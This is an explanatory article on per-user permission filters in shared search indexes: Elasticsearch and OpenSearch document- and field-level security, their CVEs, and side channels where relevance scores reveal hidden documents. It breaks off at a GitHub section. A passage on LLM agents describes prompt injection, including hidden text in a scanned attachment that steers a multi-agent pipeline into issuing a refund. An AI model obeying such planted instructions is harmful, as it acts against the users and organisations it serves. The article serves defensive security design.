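# Per-user document filters in a shared search index: enforcement by the search engine and by the application, for people and for LLM agents

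## Shared indexes, permission filters and where the filter can sit

A search index is a data structure that a search engine builds from a collection of documents ahead of time, so that it can answer queries without opening them. In most organisations, those documents have different permissions. For example, everyone may read the staff handbook, but only the payroll team may read the salary files. A shared index covers all the documents, and a permission filter limits each user's results to the ones they may read. In engine enforcement, the search engine or database derives the filter from the authenticated user and applies it to every query. In application-layer filtering, the application between the user and the engine, such as an intranet search page or a chat assistant, works out what the user may see and either adds a filter to the query or removes results afterwards.

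Suppose an index holds 1,000 company documents, and Ben, an engineer, is allowed to read 40 of them. The project name "falcon" occurs in six documents, none of which Ben is allowed to read.

### Why organisations share an index

The alternative to a shared index is one index per user. *A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments* (Büttcher and Clarke, 2005) found that most desktop search tools of the time worked this way. This design is very safe because the indexing program runs with the user's own rights, so it cannot index a file that the user may not open. But about half of the files on a typical Unix machine are readable by every user, and each personal index duplicates the data for those files. Making a private file readable by everyone also means updating every index on the machine.

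In *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025), building one index per role (a job function such as "finance", which usually covers many people) took 27 times the storage of a single index. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) uses two ratios to measure the trade-off between storage and search effort. Storage amplification is the number of stored items divided by the size of the collection. Query amplification is the average effort a query takes relative to searching an index that contains only permitted items. A single shared index has a storage amplification of 1 and the worst query amplification, because much of the search effort goes into documents the user isn't allowed to see. Separate indexes reverse this. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) adds that when a company serves several customers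 or business units ("tenants") from one system, duplicating the whole stack for each tenant makes costs grow with the number of tenants, however little each one uses it.

### What the index stores

An inverted index, the classic structure for keyword search, stores, for each term, a list of the places where it occurs. To answer the query "falcon", the engine fetches that term's list and ranks the matches, commonly with a formula that gives more weight to rare terms. In the formula that Büttcher and Clarke describe, a term's weight is log(N / n), where N is the number of documents in the index and n is the term's document frequency, the number of documents that contain it. In an index of 1,000 documents, with logarithms to base 2, "falcon" has a weight of log(1000/6), about 7.4, if it occurs in 6 documents, while a word that occurs in 500 has a weight of 1. Unless the engine is designed to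 compute it otherwise, the weight depends on all documents in the index, including those hidden from the user.

A vector index stores embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. To answer a query, the system computes the query's embedding and looks for its nearest neighbours. Comparing the query with every document would be slow, so many systems use HNSW ("hierarchical navigable small world"), a layered graph that links each embedding to others nearby. The search starts in a sparse top layer, moves greedily towards the query, and then explores the dense bottom layer more carefully, keeping a queue of the best candidates found so far. The search is approximate and can miss a good match.

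Both kinds of index rank documents by relevance, regardless of whether the user is allowed to read them. Arceo and Narsing tested this with 300 synthetic documents belonging to three departments. When users in one department asked for another's material with no filter in place, 98 to 100 per cent of the queries returned at least one forbidden passage.

### Language models and agents as searchers

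Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer. OpenFGA, a permission service for applications, warns in its RAG guide that if the fetching step ignores permissions, users receive answers derived from documents they should not have. Ben could then learn the contents of a forbidden document from the model's answer without even seeing its title.

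An agent is a language model that runs tool calls, such as searches, and uses each result to choose another call or to answer. Arceo and Narsing point out that agents often call tools with their own credentials, without checking the user's rights. Such a login, called a service credential, belongs to the application or agent and can usually be used to read more than any single user may. Ordinary search pages have long used service credentials, but with an agent, a model chooses the queries. If the credential gives access to all 1,000 documents, only the agent's own code can keep Ben from seeing the six about falcon. The alternative is a delegated identity, a credential that lets the agent act with Ben's rights.

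Agents are also open to prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a document or message as if it were an instruction from its user. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an invented but plausible example. A government office receives a citizen's complaint with a scanned attachment. The scan contains an instruction to refund 5,000 rupees, in text that people can't see but the model can read. One agent summarises the attachment, another drafts the decision, and a third has the payment tool.

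The attacker needs no special access for this. Planting the text in a document of low classification is enough, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences. A filter can therefore be right about all of Ben's 40 documents and still admit one that steers his agent. The filter can, however, limit what a misled system fetches. Arceo and Narsing sent 90 adversarial prompts, some impersonating a privileged role. Without a filter, 62 to 80 per cent of the prompts retrieved another tenant's data. None did with a filter, because the permission check does not depend on what the prompt claims.

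### Who decides the filter, and when it acts

Who decides what a permission filter contains is a separate question from when the filter takes effect during a search, though discussions often merge the two. The terms "pre-filtering" and "post-filtering" refer only to when it takes effect. Pre-filtering restricts the candidates before ranking, so Ben's ten best results all come from his 40 documents. Post-filtering ranks all 1,000 documents and then removes the ones he isn't allowed to see.

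An application can supply the filter at any stage. GitLab, a code-hosting platform, used a single index in the search engine Elasticsearch, and its own code wrote the permission checks into each query, which restricts the candidates before ranking (GitLab, 2020). Microsoft's *Security filters for trimming results in Azure AI Search* describes a similar pattern for the company's hosted search service, in which each document carries a list of group identifiers and the application sends the current user's groups as a filter. On a vector query, such a filter can act during the search. According to Microsoft's *Add a filter to a vector query in Azure AI Search*, the "preFilter" mode, despite its name, tests the filter while the engine walks the graph, and the engine extends the walk until it has enough permitted results. OpenFGA's guide describes filtering after ranking, in which the application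 checks each hit from a vector search against the permission service and passes on only those the user may view.

Engines can apply the filter at the same stages. In Wumpus, a file search engine that includes Büttcher and Clarke's design, a security component cuts each term's list down to the user's files before the ranking code receives it. Arceo and Narsing's framework, OGX, derives the filter from the user's login token, and a vector store that supports such filtering applies it during the search. OGX is a server in front of the store, but it belongs with the engines as long as clients can reach the store only through it. PostgreSQL, a relational database, offers row-level security, which lets administrators attach a permission rule to a table. In the setup that Zhong and colleagues tested, the database applied the rule after the vector search had produced its candidates.

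| | Before ranking | During ranking | After ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The application decides** | GitLab: permission checks in each Elasticsearch query | Microsoft: the user's groups as a filter on a vector query in "preFilter" mode | OpenFGA: a check on each hit |
| **The engine decides** | Büttcher and Clarke: Wumpus cuts the term lists | Arceo and Narsing: a filter from the login token, applied by the vector store | Zhong and colleagues: PostgreSQL row-level security over a vector index |

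The GitLab and Azure filters in the upper row run inside the engine, but they are not engine enforcement because they depend on the application. If a programmer adds a second search box and forgets the line that sends Ben's groups, the engine still receives a valid query under a valid service credential, and it returns whatever matches among all 1,000 documents.

The timing of the filter also matters because filtering after ranking can leave a user with too few results. Suppose Ben wants ten documents and the application filters after ranking. If the documents he can read are spread evenly through the ranking, the top ten contain 0.4 of one on average. OpenFGA advises fetching two to three times as many candidates as needed, but thirty candidates would still leave Ben with about one. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a paper on vector stores that take in new documents continuously,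 shows that if the user wants k results and the system fetches αk candidates, the list falls short whenever the hidden share of those candidates exceeds 1 − 1/α. Ben's hidden share averages 96 per cent, so he needs α = 25, or 250 candidates. Even 250 will be too few for a query on a subject where nearly every document is secret.

Arceo and Narsing tested filtering after the search, fetching five times the target number of results before applying the filter. Recall, the share of the correct results that a search returns, fell from 1.000 in a collection of 100 passages to 0.002 in one of 50,000. Filtering during the search avoids this shortfall but takes longer. In Microsoft's tests on a million documents, "preFilter" was about seven times slower than filtering afterwards when the filter admitted fewer than 2 per cent of the documents.

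### View consistency

Keeping the six falcon documents out of Ben's list is the minimum. Büttcher and Clarke set a stricter standard. They consider a result inconsistent with the user's view if any aspect of it, such as the order of the files, depends on the content of files that the user cannot read. View consistency means that no result has such a dependence, so every result Ben can obtain must stay the same if somebody deletes the 960 documents he may not read or replaces them with 960 others.

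A search for "falcon" should therefore give Ben the same empty page as a word that nobody at the company has written. A page that reads "6 results, 0 visible" fails this test, and so does a search box that completes "fal" to "falcon". Post-filtering makes such leaks likely. Microsoft's *Custom security trimming for Search in SharePoint*, a guide for developers on the company's document platform, warns that code which removes results after the query does not update the refiners, the categories shown beside the results, so their counts can exceed the number of visible hits. This is one reason Microsoft recommends rewriting the query before it runs. A short list of results can also reveal hidden documents. If Ben asks for ten documents and gets two, he can guess that hidden ones ranked above others he is allowed to see.

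Pre-filtering removes these signals but does not guarantee view consistency. An engine can restrict the candidates to Ben's 40 documents and still weight the query terms by their frequency across all 1,000. Büttcher and Clarke used this dependence to count hidden files. Wumpus is view-consistent because it computes the frequencies from lists already filtered for the user. In a vector index, the distance between a query and a document does not depend on other documents. But the graph's links are built from the whole collection, so hidden documents can affect which of Ben's documents an approximate search finds.

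Some failures of the test are minor, since a slightly different order among Ben's own documents may tell him nothing he can use. But even word counts can leak secrets. In Büttcher and Clarke's example, an industrial spy who tracks how often the names of certain chemicals occur in a company's files can work out which ones go into a new process without opening a file. Response times can also depend on hidden documents. Arceo and Narsing excluded timing from their threat model, so their finding of zero leakage covers only the returned passages and is narrower than view consistency.

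### The case for each side

One reason to filter in the application is that the permission rules originate outside the search engine. A company's documents may come from Google Drive, Confluence and SharePoint, each with its own permissions, which have to be combined. In OpenFGA's design, a synchronisation process copies them into one permission service, which the application consults. Some rules are also hard to express as a query filter. Microsoft gives the example of a SharePoint document that users may see only during business hours in their local time.

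A check after the search can consult the authoritative record of permissions, as *Bounded Provisional Visibility* points out, whereas a filter inside the index may lag behind it. If Ben loses access to a document at noon, the later check can apply the change before the index does. For someone with as few documents as Ben, the application can also avoid the shortfall of post-filtering by listing the permitted documents first and searching only among those. OpenFGA's *Search With Permissions* suggests this approach, which is practical up to roughly a thousand permitted documents. Beyond that, it recommends a local copy of the permission data, with a final check for rights that have since been revoked.

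The argument for having the engine derive the filter is that the filter then applies to the main search page, the export function, and any reporting script written without permissions in mind. Arceo and Narsing's experiment separates this benefit from the effect of the filter itself. Their filter stopped all leakage even when the client program ran the agent's loop and was responsible for calling the filtered search. But a compromised client could call the unfiltered search instead, and would then leak on nearly every probe. Running the loop on the server prevented this, but added about three seconds per request in their setup.

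GitLab's experience is the best practical evidence, and it partly supports each side. Its programmers had to rewrite the platform's permission rules (project visibility, inheritance from groups, confidential items) in Elasticsearch's query language, which led to "a continuous stream of security vulnerabilities". They then added a second filter in the application, which rechecked the results with the permission code that the rest of GitLab already used, and the vulnerabilities mostly disappeared. This filter also raised an alarm whenever it removed a result, because a removal meant that the query might have a bug. GitLab's *Advanced search development guidelines* still include both steps and still call for particular care in reviewing the code that builds the queries.

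If the search engine had enforced the permission rules, GitLab would still have had to translate them into a form the engine can apply. But the rules would have been in one policy instead of in every kind of query, which would have left fewer places for mistakes. Rechecking the finished result list can remove hidden documents from it, but can't correct counts or ranking weights that the engine has already computed from those documents.

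## Elasticsearch: role queries and field lists applied by the engine

GitLab wrote its permission checks into each query, but Elasticsearch can also store the policy itself. An administrator defines roles, such as "engineer", and assigns them to users. Document-level security (DLS) adds a query to a role to select the documents that the role lets users read. Each document is made up of named fields, such as its title, and field-level security (FLS) limits which of them the role lets users read. Elastic, the company that develops Elasticsearch, describes both features in its manual page *Controlling access at the document and field level*. Once Ben has such a role, the engine applies it to every search under his login, whichever program sends it.

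### One search, from login to result

Suppose the company's 1,000 documents are in an index called `company-docs`. Each has a title, a body, the identifier of the group that may read it, and a field of review notes for managers. A role for Ben and his colleagues could look like this:

```json
{
  "indices": [
    {
      "names": ["company-docs"],
      "privileges": ["read"],
      "query": {
        "template": {
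          "source": {
            "term": { "group_id": "{{_user.metadata.group_id}}" }
          }
        }
      },
      "field_security": { "grant": ["title", "body"] }
    }
  ]
}
```

When Ben logs in, Elasticsearch checks his credentials against a "realm", a source of user accounts such as the company's LDAP directory. The engine then has his username and, if the company supplies them, his full name, email address and custom metadata. Ben's metadata includes the group "engineering".

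The engine also looks up Ben's roles, which often follow from his groups in the directory. According to Elastic's *Security limitations*, the LDAP realm does not discover nested groups. If Ben belongs to "backend", and "backend" belongs to "engineering", the realm finds only "backend". The realm for Active Directory, Microsoft's directory service, does find nested groups. A missed group can leave Ben without a role and so with too few documents, but not with too many, because an additional role in Elasticsearch never takes rights away.

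The engine fills the double-brace placeholder in the role definition with a value from Ben's account, so he can't change it by editing his search. The role query becomes "group_id equals engineering", which matches 40 documents. For a colleague in payroll, the same role would select payroll's documents. If people belong to several groups, the template can insert a list instead of one value.

A document must then match both the role query and Ben's own query. If he searches for "release", which occurs in 150 documents, and 12 of those belong to engineering, he gets 12 results. A search for "falcon" returns no results.

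The engine also withholds fields that the role does not grant. Ben's results contain titles and bodies but no review notes, and his searches of the review notes find nothing. A few metadata fields, including each document's identifier and the name of its index, stay readable whatever the role grants. An identifier built from an employee's name would therefore reveal the name even if the role hid the name field.

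An administrator could also have granted all fields except the review notes. That rule is shorter, but if somebody later adds a salary field to the documents, Ben can read it immediately. With a list of granted fields, a new field stays hidden until somebody adds it to the list.

### How a document gets its owner

A role query can only test what the documents contain, so each document needs a group or an owner. Elasticsearch can add the owner as documents arrive. An ingest pipeline is a series of steps that process a document before the engine indexes it. One of the available steps, the "set security user" processor, copies details of the authenticated user into the document. If Ben stores a test report, the indexed version could look like this:

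```json
{
  "title": "Load test, March",
  "body": "The server failed at 900 requests per second.",
  "owner": { "username": "ben", "roles": ["engineer"] }
}
```

A role query that compares `owner.username` with the current username then gives each person their own documents. If a program logs in with an API key, the processor also adds the key's ID and name.

The processor records the user who sent a document, and that user may not be its owner. If a synchronisation program copies files from SharePoint under its own login, the processor records the program as the sender of every document, so the program has to copy the real permissions separately.

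DLS does not apply to writing either. If Ben and a colleague each store a document under the identifier "notes-1", the second document can overwrite the first, so Elastic tells companies to use different identifiers for each user. This is hard to reconcile with the same page's advice that users under DLS or FLS should not write to the index at all.

When Ben moves to another team, an administrator changes one value in his account. Opening 500 old documents to a second team takes more work, because the administrator has to change each document or add a role query that covers them all.

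### Why the filter sits below the query

Elastic introduced both features in version 2.0 of Shield, then the name of its security plugin. Elastic's *Securing fields and documents with Shield* explains why its developers did not just filter the engine's responses. Removing forbidden items from a response would leave the total number of hits unchanged, so users could tell that some were hidden. Users could also still query a hidden field or run aggregations on it, which return summaries such as counts and sums instead of documents.

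The developers also considered rewriting each request before it runs. But a request can contain many nested queries and aggregations, and it is unclear what should replace a forbidden part. Elasticsearch has many interfaces, and because their structures differ, each would need its own check. A mistake in any of these checks, in that version or a later one, could leak data.

Elasticsearch applies the filter in Lucene, the software library it uses to store and search data. An Elasticsearch index consists of one or more shards, each of which is a Lucene index, and Lucene keeps separate data structures for each field. Queries and aggregations treat a field hidden at this level as if it did not exist. The filter hides documents in a similar way. Searches, requests for a single document and requests for field statistics all read from Lucene, so the same filter can cover them all.

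Elastic demonstrates field-level security (FLS) with a support ticket that has six fields. A support engineer who searches for low-severity tickets gets one hit with all six fields. A customer who runs the same search gets the hit with only the subject, message and severity. The time spent, the escalation flag and the support team's private notes are missing, and the customer gets no results when searching on them.

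This design goes further than GitLab's recheck of finished results, but it does not provide view consistency, because relevance scores use statistics from the whole index and users can write searches that return aggregate information about hidden documents.

### How roles combine

If a user has several roles for the same index, Elasticsearch joins their document queries with OR, so the user can read a document if any of the queries matches it. It also merges the fields the roles grant. A role without a document query gives access to all documents, and a role without a field list gives access to all fields.

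Suppose the company gives every employee a general "reader" role for `company-docs`, and the administrator forgets to add a query to it. Ben's engineer role no longer limits him, and he can read all 1,000 documents. The same thing happens when a programmer adds a second search box and forgets to send Ben's groups. But an administrator can review a few dozen roles more easily than every query in every program.

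An exception in a role's field list limits only the fields which that role grants. In one of Elastic's examples, a role grants all fields whose names begin with `a.`, except those that begin with `a.b`. A second role grants the fields that begin with `a.b`, except those that begin with `a.b.c`. A user with both roles can read every field that begins with `a.`, except those that begin with `a.b.c`.

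The combined permissions are harder to predict when one role restricts fields and another restricts documents. In Elastic's example, `role_a` grants only the `address` field but in all documents of an index, and `role_b` grants all fields but only in some documents. A user with both roles can read every field in every document, because Elasticsearch combines document and field permissions separately, taking all documents from `role_a` and all fields from `role_b`. An administrator might instead expect the user to see every address, plus the other fields only in the documents that `role_b` covers.

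Suppose the index has 1,000 documents with ten fields each, and `role_b` covers 40 of the documents. Separately, the roles grant access to the address in all 1,000 documents and the other nine fields in 40 of them, a total of 1,360 values. A user with both roles can read all 10,000 values, including 8,640 that neither role grants alone.

Elastic advises companies that need both kinds of restriction to consider splitting the documents by index. This helps because Elasticsearch combines roles separately for each index. If the 40 documents have their own index, `role_a` can grant the address field in both indexes, and `role_b` can grant all fields in the small one. The user then reads 400 values in the small index and 960 addresses in the large one, which makes 1,360 again. But the company loses part of the benefit of a shared index, and the method becomes impractical if many groups need different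 fields from overlapping sets of documents.

### What Elasticsearch switches off

Elasticsearch disables or restricts several features for users under DLS. The limits in the last two rows of the table also apply under FLS. Elastic's manual gives a reason for only some of these limits.

| Feature | What happens | Reason Elastic gives |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesters, which propose corrections or completions for a search word | Elasticsearch ignores them | None |
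| Profiling, which shows how the engine ran a query | Unavailable | None |
| Terms enumeration, which lists terms in the index | Returns no terms | None |
| Role queries that fetch their values from another document | Unsupported | They require remote calls |
| "Now" in date ranges | Unsupported | None |
| Updates to documents, singly or in bulk | Unsupported | These features are for read-only accounts |
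| Cloning, shrinking or splitting an index, and changing aliases | Unavailable | They make contents accessible under another name |

The first and third limits probably exist because both features draw on the stored terms of the whole index. If a suggester corrected "falcom" to "falcon", Ben would learn that the word occurs in some document. Elastic had already asked, in the discussion of Shield, what the profile of a rewritten request would look like.

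A DLS role query cannot fetch values from another document, so companies cannot keep each user's list of permitted projects in a separate document for the query to consult. They have to put the list in the user's account or the permissions in the documents being searched. Because role queries also cannot use "now", they cannot open a financial report at noon on Friday or, in Microsoft's example, show users a document only during business hours. A person or program has to change the document or the role at the right time.

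Copies are a risk because a role applies to indexes by name. If a user could clone `company-docs` under another name, a role without restrictions might cover the copy.

### Why a filtered alias is not a substitute

An alias is another name for one or more indexes, and a filtered alias also has a query that limits which documents a search can return. The company could create an alias `engineering-docs` for `company-docs` that includes only documents with the group "engineering". A search using the alias would return matches from the same 40 documents that Ben's role lets him read.

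Elastic warns that this is not a secure way to restrict access to documents, because some requests on an alias return information about the indexes behind it. If Ben requests the mapping (the list of fields and their types) of `engineering-docs`, he receives the name `company-docs` and that index's full mapping. The mapping could include a field such as `falcon_budget` that no engineering document uses. Elastic advises companies to keep confidential information out of index and field names until it has fixed the problem.

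DLS is safer than an alias filter largely because a role query applies to a user's searches under any name. If Ben may also search `company-docs` directly, he can avoid the alias filter by doing so, but a role query still applies unless one of his other roles lifts it. This difference matters more than the leak of names, since Elastic acknowledges that users under DLS can also learn field names that occur only in hidden documents.

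### CVE-2021-22135

In 2021, Elastic disclosed a flaw in the mechanism that switches off suggesters and profiling. Certain queries could turn both features back on for an index under DLS, which could let an attacker discover that hidden documents and fields existed. The flaw affected all versions before 7.11.2 except 6.8.15, which fixed it for the older 6.x series. Elastic knew of no workaround. Tenable's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2021-22135* (2021), gives the publication date as 13 May.

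Elastic did not publish the queries. If Ben had found one of them, he might have used a suggester to learn that "falcon" occurs somewhere in the index, though not what the six documents contain.

Elastic rated the flaw's severity at 3.1 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 5.3. *CVE-2021-22135*, by the open-source software distributor Red Hat, also gives 3.1 and explains why the scores differ. NVD assumes that the attack is easy and requires no account, while Red Hat assumes that it is difficult and requires a low-privileged account. Red Hat's assumption about the account seems more realistic, since DLS restricts users who have a role. Red Hat adds that the flaw did not affect the open-source version of Elasticsearch, because DLS and FLS are enterprise-only features.

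The flaw also weakens the argument for a single filter in Lucene. Elastic disabled suggesters and profiling, evidently because the filter did not make them safe. To disable a feature, Elasticsearch has to detect every request that might use it, and Elastic's developers had put the filter in Lucene partly to avoid such checks.

### Other flaws from 2020 to 2026

Elastic disclosed at least seven other flaws in DLS or FLS during this period, most of them in 2020 and 2021. They have several causes, although Elastic's descriptions are brief and sometimes don't make the cause clear.

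Some flaws arose because the engine failed to preserve the user's permissions while running a query. According to Elastic, CVE-2020-7020 affected certain complex queries, which could then reveal that hidden documents existed. NVD's *CVE-2020-7020* (2020) records that Elastic classed the flaw as a "Privilege Context Switching Error", a mistake in changing from one set of rights to another. CVE-2021-22137, which Elastic disclosed together with the suggester flaw, had a similar effect in cross-cluster search, where one query covers several Elasticsearch installations.

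CVE-2024-12539 may be the same kind of flaw as these two, but Elastic said only that certain queries could circumvent DLS. It was more serious in one respect, because an attacker could access the documents themselves. The flaw affected only versions 8.16.0 and 8.16.1, so a change in 8.16.0 probably introduced it. Elastic had no indication that anyone had exploited it.

CVE-2020-7019 is a flaw in Elasticsearch's scrolling searches, which deliver a long list of results in batches. According to Elastic, if Ben ran the same query that a more privileged colleague had recently run, he could receive fields that field-level security should have hidden. The engine had apparently kept something from the colleague's search and reused it. Caching in a shared index generally carries this risk, because two users can send identical queries and be entitled to different results.

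Two other flaws affected requests for documents by identifier and searches of snapshots. Elasticsearch makes changes to documents searchable in periodic refreshes, but a user can request a document by its identifier before the next refresh. In CVE-2021-22134, Elasticsearch did not properly apply DLS and FLS when a user requested a recently updated document this way. Elastic notes that an attacker had to know the identifier. CVE-2021-22147 involved searchable snapshots, which let users search backup copies of an index. Elastic found that versions 7.11.0 to 7.13.4 did not apply DLS or FLS to these snapshots, so a company with correctly written roles could still have exposed restricted documents by making a snapshot searchable.

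The last flaw, CVE-2024-23445, resembles the problem with `role_a` and `role_b`. A cross-cluster API key lets one Elasticsearch installation use data in another, and it can grant search, replication (copying an index) or both. DLS and FLS can restrict the search but not the replication. Elastic reported that a key granting both for the same index lost its search restrictions. Elasticsearch refuses to create a combined key if the search part uses DLS or FLS, so the manual now tells administrators to create two separate keys.

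All eight flaws were in Elasticsearch, so an administrator could not have prevented them by writing better roles. Upgrading the engine fixed them for every application. But a flaw in the engine also exposes every application that relies on it. An application that rechecks results, as GitLab's does, could catch some of the leaks. For instance, a recheck would have removed a forbidden document that CVE-2024-12539 let through, but it would not have stopped a suggester from completing a secret word.

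Other flaws occur in programs that query Elasticsearch under their own accounts, so Elasticsearch doesn't apply the user's role. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-72672* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one in Kibana, Elastic's program for dashboards and administration. A Kibana feature that suggests field values used the program's internal account and checked only whether the user was allowed to use the feature. Users who weren't allowed to read the underlying index could retrieve values from it, including command lines, which often contain passwords or other credentials. In its advisory ESA-2026-21, Elastic reports a similar problem in Fleet, the part of Kibana that manages data-collecting programs. A DLS rule on Ben's role would not have helped in either case, although neither flaw is in DLS itself.

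Elastic continues to disclose vulnerabilities. CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans les produits Elastic* (2026), a notice from the French government's computer emergency team, refers to 29 Elastic bulletins dated 1 December 2026, several of them about Elasticsearch. The notice lists risks to confidentiality but doesn't attribute any to DLS or FLS.

### How OpenSearch differs

OpenSearch is a fork of Elasticsearch that other developers have maintained since a licence change in 2021. OpenSearch's *Document-level security* describes two ways to apply a role query. In Lucene-level mode, the security plugin changes Lucene's queries and data structures directly, which is efficient but does not allow role queries that look up values elsewhere. In filter-level mode, the plugin modifies the incoming request, which allows lookups. The default "adaptive" mode uses the filter level when a role query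 contains a lookup, and the Lucene level otherwise.

OpenSearch thus supports the design in which a separate document holds each user's list of projects. But in filter-level mode, users can read the protected index only by searching it or fetching documents by identifier, singly or in batches. This restriction avoids much of the difficulty that led Elastic's developers to reject rewriting, since the plugin doesn't have to handle every interface.

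OpenSearch also joins several document queries with OR, but by default a role without a query does not lift the restrictions of another role. If Ben has the engineer role and an unrestricted reader role, he sees all 1,000 documents in Elasticsearch and 40 in OpenSearch. An administrator can get Elasticsearch's behaviour by turning on `plugins.security.dfm_empty_overrides_all`. Hosted versions may differ. Oracle's *Document Level Security in Search with OpenSearch* states that the more expansive role applies. A company that moves its roles from one product to another therefore needs to test what each user can read, even if the role definitions look the same.

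The OpenSearch manual also warns about an easy mistake in role queries. If the field that holds usernames is ordinary text, the engine splits its contents into words at hyphens and some other characters, so a role query for "User-1" may fail to distinguish that user from "User-2". The engine can then enforce the query exactly as written and still give Ben a colleague's documents. Storing the field as a "keyword" prevents this, because the engine then compares the whole value.

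OpenSearch has also had disclosure flaws, some with similar causes. GitLab's *Advisories for Maven/Org.opensearch.plugin/Opensearch-Security package* lists one from 2022 in which the plugin did not filter requests whose search pattern matched an index with an alias. In a 2023 flaw, two simultaneous requests could, in extremely rare cases, make the engine apply the access rules incorrectly. In a 2026 flaw, the plugin did not correctly apply DLS to linked documents when a search followed links between parent and child documents, so users could read contents that their roles should have hidden.

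Two flaws from 2025 show that hiding a value in the results is not enough if users can still search on it. GitLab's *GHSA-2rjv-cv85-xhgm* (2025) describes how OpenSearch removed an object, such as a customer record, from the results when a role excluded it, but still let users search on the fields inside it, such as a telephone number. The other flaw affected field masking, which replaces a value in the results with a redacted one. For several types of field, including IP addresses, the original value remained searchable, and users could reconstruct it with range queries. Ben could search for addresses in the lower half of all possible addresses, check whether the document appears in the results, and then keep halving the remaining range. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, so 32 such searches would identify it exactly.

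## Ranking scores that reveal hidden documents: desktop search in 2005 and GitHub in 2017

Search engines usually sort results by a relevance score, and many return the scores to the program that sent the query. The weights behind these scores usually come from the whole index, so even when a filter removes every forbidden document from Ben's results, those documents can still affect the scores, or even the order, of the remaining results.

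### How Ben's own score counts hidden documents

Rare words count for more in a relevance score. Wang, Grubbs and colleagues, in *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes* (2017), use this version of the weight, which has the name "inverse document frequency" (idf):

idf = 1 + log(N / (df + 1))

N is again the number of documents in the index, and df is the word's document frequency. In the simplest scoring formula, a document's score for a one-word query is this weight multiplied by the number of times the word occurs in the document. The weight is the same for every result of a one-word query, so it affects their scores but not their order. Engines usually store the document frequency beside each word's list to save time.

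Suppose Ben adds two one-word documents to the company's index. One contains "falcon", and the other contains a random string that nobody has used before. The index now has 1,002 documents. Ben searches for each word and gets only his own document each time, with these scores (using natural logarithms):

| Word | Documents that contain it | Score of Ben's document |
|---|---|---|
| "falcon" | 7 (Ben's and six hidden ones) | 1 + ln(1002/8) = 5.83 |
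| Random string | 1 (Ben's) | 1 + ln(1002/2) = 7.22 |

The scores differ by ln(8/2), or about 1.39. N cancels out, so Ben doesn't need to know the size of the index. He knows that the random string has a document frequency of 1, so he can calculate from the difference that "falcon" has a document frequency of 7. One of those seven documents is his own, and the other six are hidden from him.

Ben's results contain no forbidden documents, but they fail the view consistency test. Deleting the six documents about falcon would raise his own document's score from 5.83 to 7.21.

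The first hidden document that contains a word lowers Ben's score by ln(3/2), or 0.41, while the hundredth lowers it by only 0.01. It is therefore easy to detect a rare word in the hidden documents, but harder to count the documents that contain a common one if the scores also fluctuate for other reasons.

Ben needs a way to add documents to the index. Elastic advises companies not to let users under document-level security (DLS) write to it, but if a synchronisation program indexes the company's shared folders, Ben can still add a document by saving a file there.

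### Two attacks from 2005

Apple's Spotlight was the only desktop search tool in Büttcher and Clarke's survey that let ordinary users search one index of the whole computer. It ranked all matching files and then removed the ones the user could not read. Büttcher and Clarke suspected that Spotlight's ranking depended on document frequencies, but they didn't know its formula. They worked out their attacks for BM25, a widely used formula that also accounts for a document's length relative to the average.

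To interpret a BM25 score, Ben needs to know the number of files and their average length. He can calculate both from the scores of a few files of his own, because he knows how many files contain his random words. In Büttcher and Clarke's version, a word that occurs in one file has a weight of log(N), and a word that occurs in two has a weight of log(N/2). If the second weight is nine tenths of the first, the computer must hold 1,024 files, because log₂(1,024) is 10 and log₂(512) is 9. Once Ben has both numbers, he can use a single score to calculate how many files contain any word he chooses.

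Hiding the scores does not prevent this, because the order of the results also depends on the weights. A BM25 search for two words returns files that contain either of them, and among files of equal length with one match each, those with the rarer word rank first. Ben can therefore compare "falcon" with a random word whose frequency he controls. Seven files contain "falcon", including his own, so if he puts the random word in six files, they rank above his falcon file, and if he puts it in eight, they rank below it. From these two results he can infer that the count is about seven.

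Ben can find any count up to 1,000 in about ten comparisons by halving the range each time. Büttcher and Clarke extended the method to more common words by putting several words in each file. Using at most 2,000 files of his own, a user could determine that a word found in 11,000 files was in somewhere from 10,990 to 11,111 of them.

They also described two more serious uses. Someone with access to secret files could send messages to another account by adding and deleting files that contain an agreed word, and the messages would not appear in a log of file access. If the engine also ranked results for whole phrases, an attacker who knew three consecutive words of a file could try every possible fourth word, then every fifth, and eventually reconstruct the text. Büttcher and Clarke did not test this, and expected it might take a long time.

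### Computing the frequencies from the user's own files

Büttcher and Clarke call their remedy query integration and use it in their search engine, Wumpus. Its ranking code receives only the entries for files that the user can search, and for every query it computes the number of files, the document frequencies and the average length from those entries. Ben's index would have 42 documents, and "falcon" and the random string would each occur in one of them. Both of his documents would score 1 + ln(42/2), or 4.04, in the simple formula.

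To do this, the engine has to give up stored frequencies. Büttcher and Clarke measured the effect on performance with 100 queries, averaging 8.7 words, on a standard test collection of 528,155 documents. They made a random share of the documents readable and compared query integration with ranking everything and filtering afterwards. They ran each test twice, once reading the word lists from disk and once with the lists already in memory ("cached").

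| Share of documents the user can read | First version, uncached | First version, cached | Optimised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 54 per cent slower | 74 per cent slower | 12 to 17 per cent slower |
| 10 per cent | 18 per cent faster | 36 per cent faster | 20 to 39 per cent faster |

Query integration was faster for users with few readable files because the engine had fewer documents to score. Ben can read 4 per cent of the company's documents, so his searches would probably be faster too. The optimised version saved time by checking permissions once for a complete match instead of for every list, wherever this gives the same result.

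The design also needs 32 bytes of memory per file to store the file's position in the index and its permissions. Büttcher and Clarke considered this a problem for computers with several million files. Ten million files would need 320 megabytes, which is little for a modern server, though a company's permission rules may take more space than Unix file permissions.

### From one computer to GitHub

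Programmers store code on GitHub in repositories, which can be public or private. GitHub's *A Whole New Code Search* (2013) announced that an Elasticsearch cluster would index code as users uploaded it. Each user's results would come from public repositories and the private ones that user could access.

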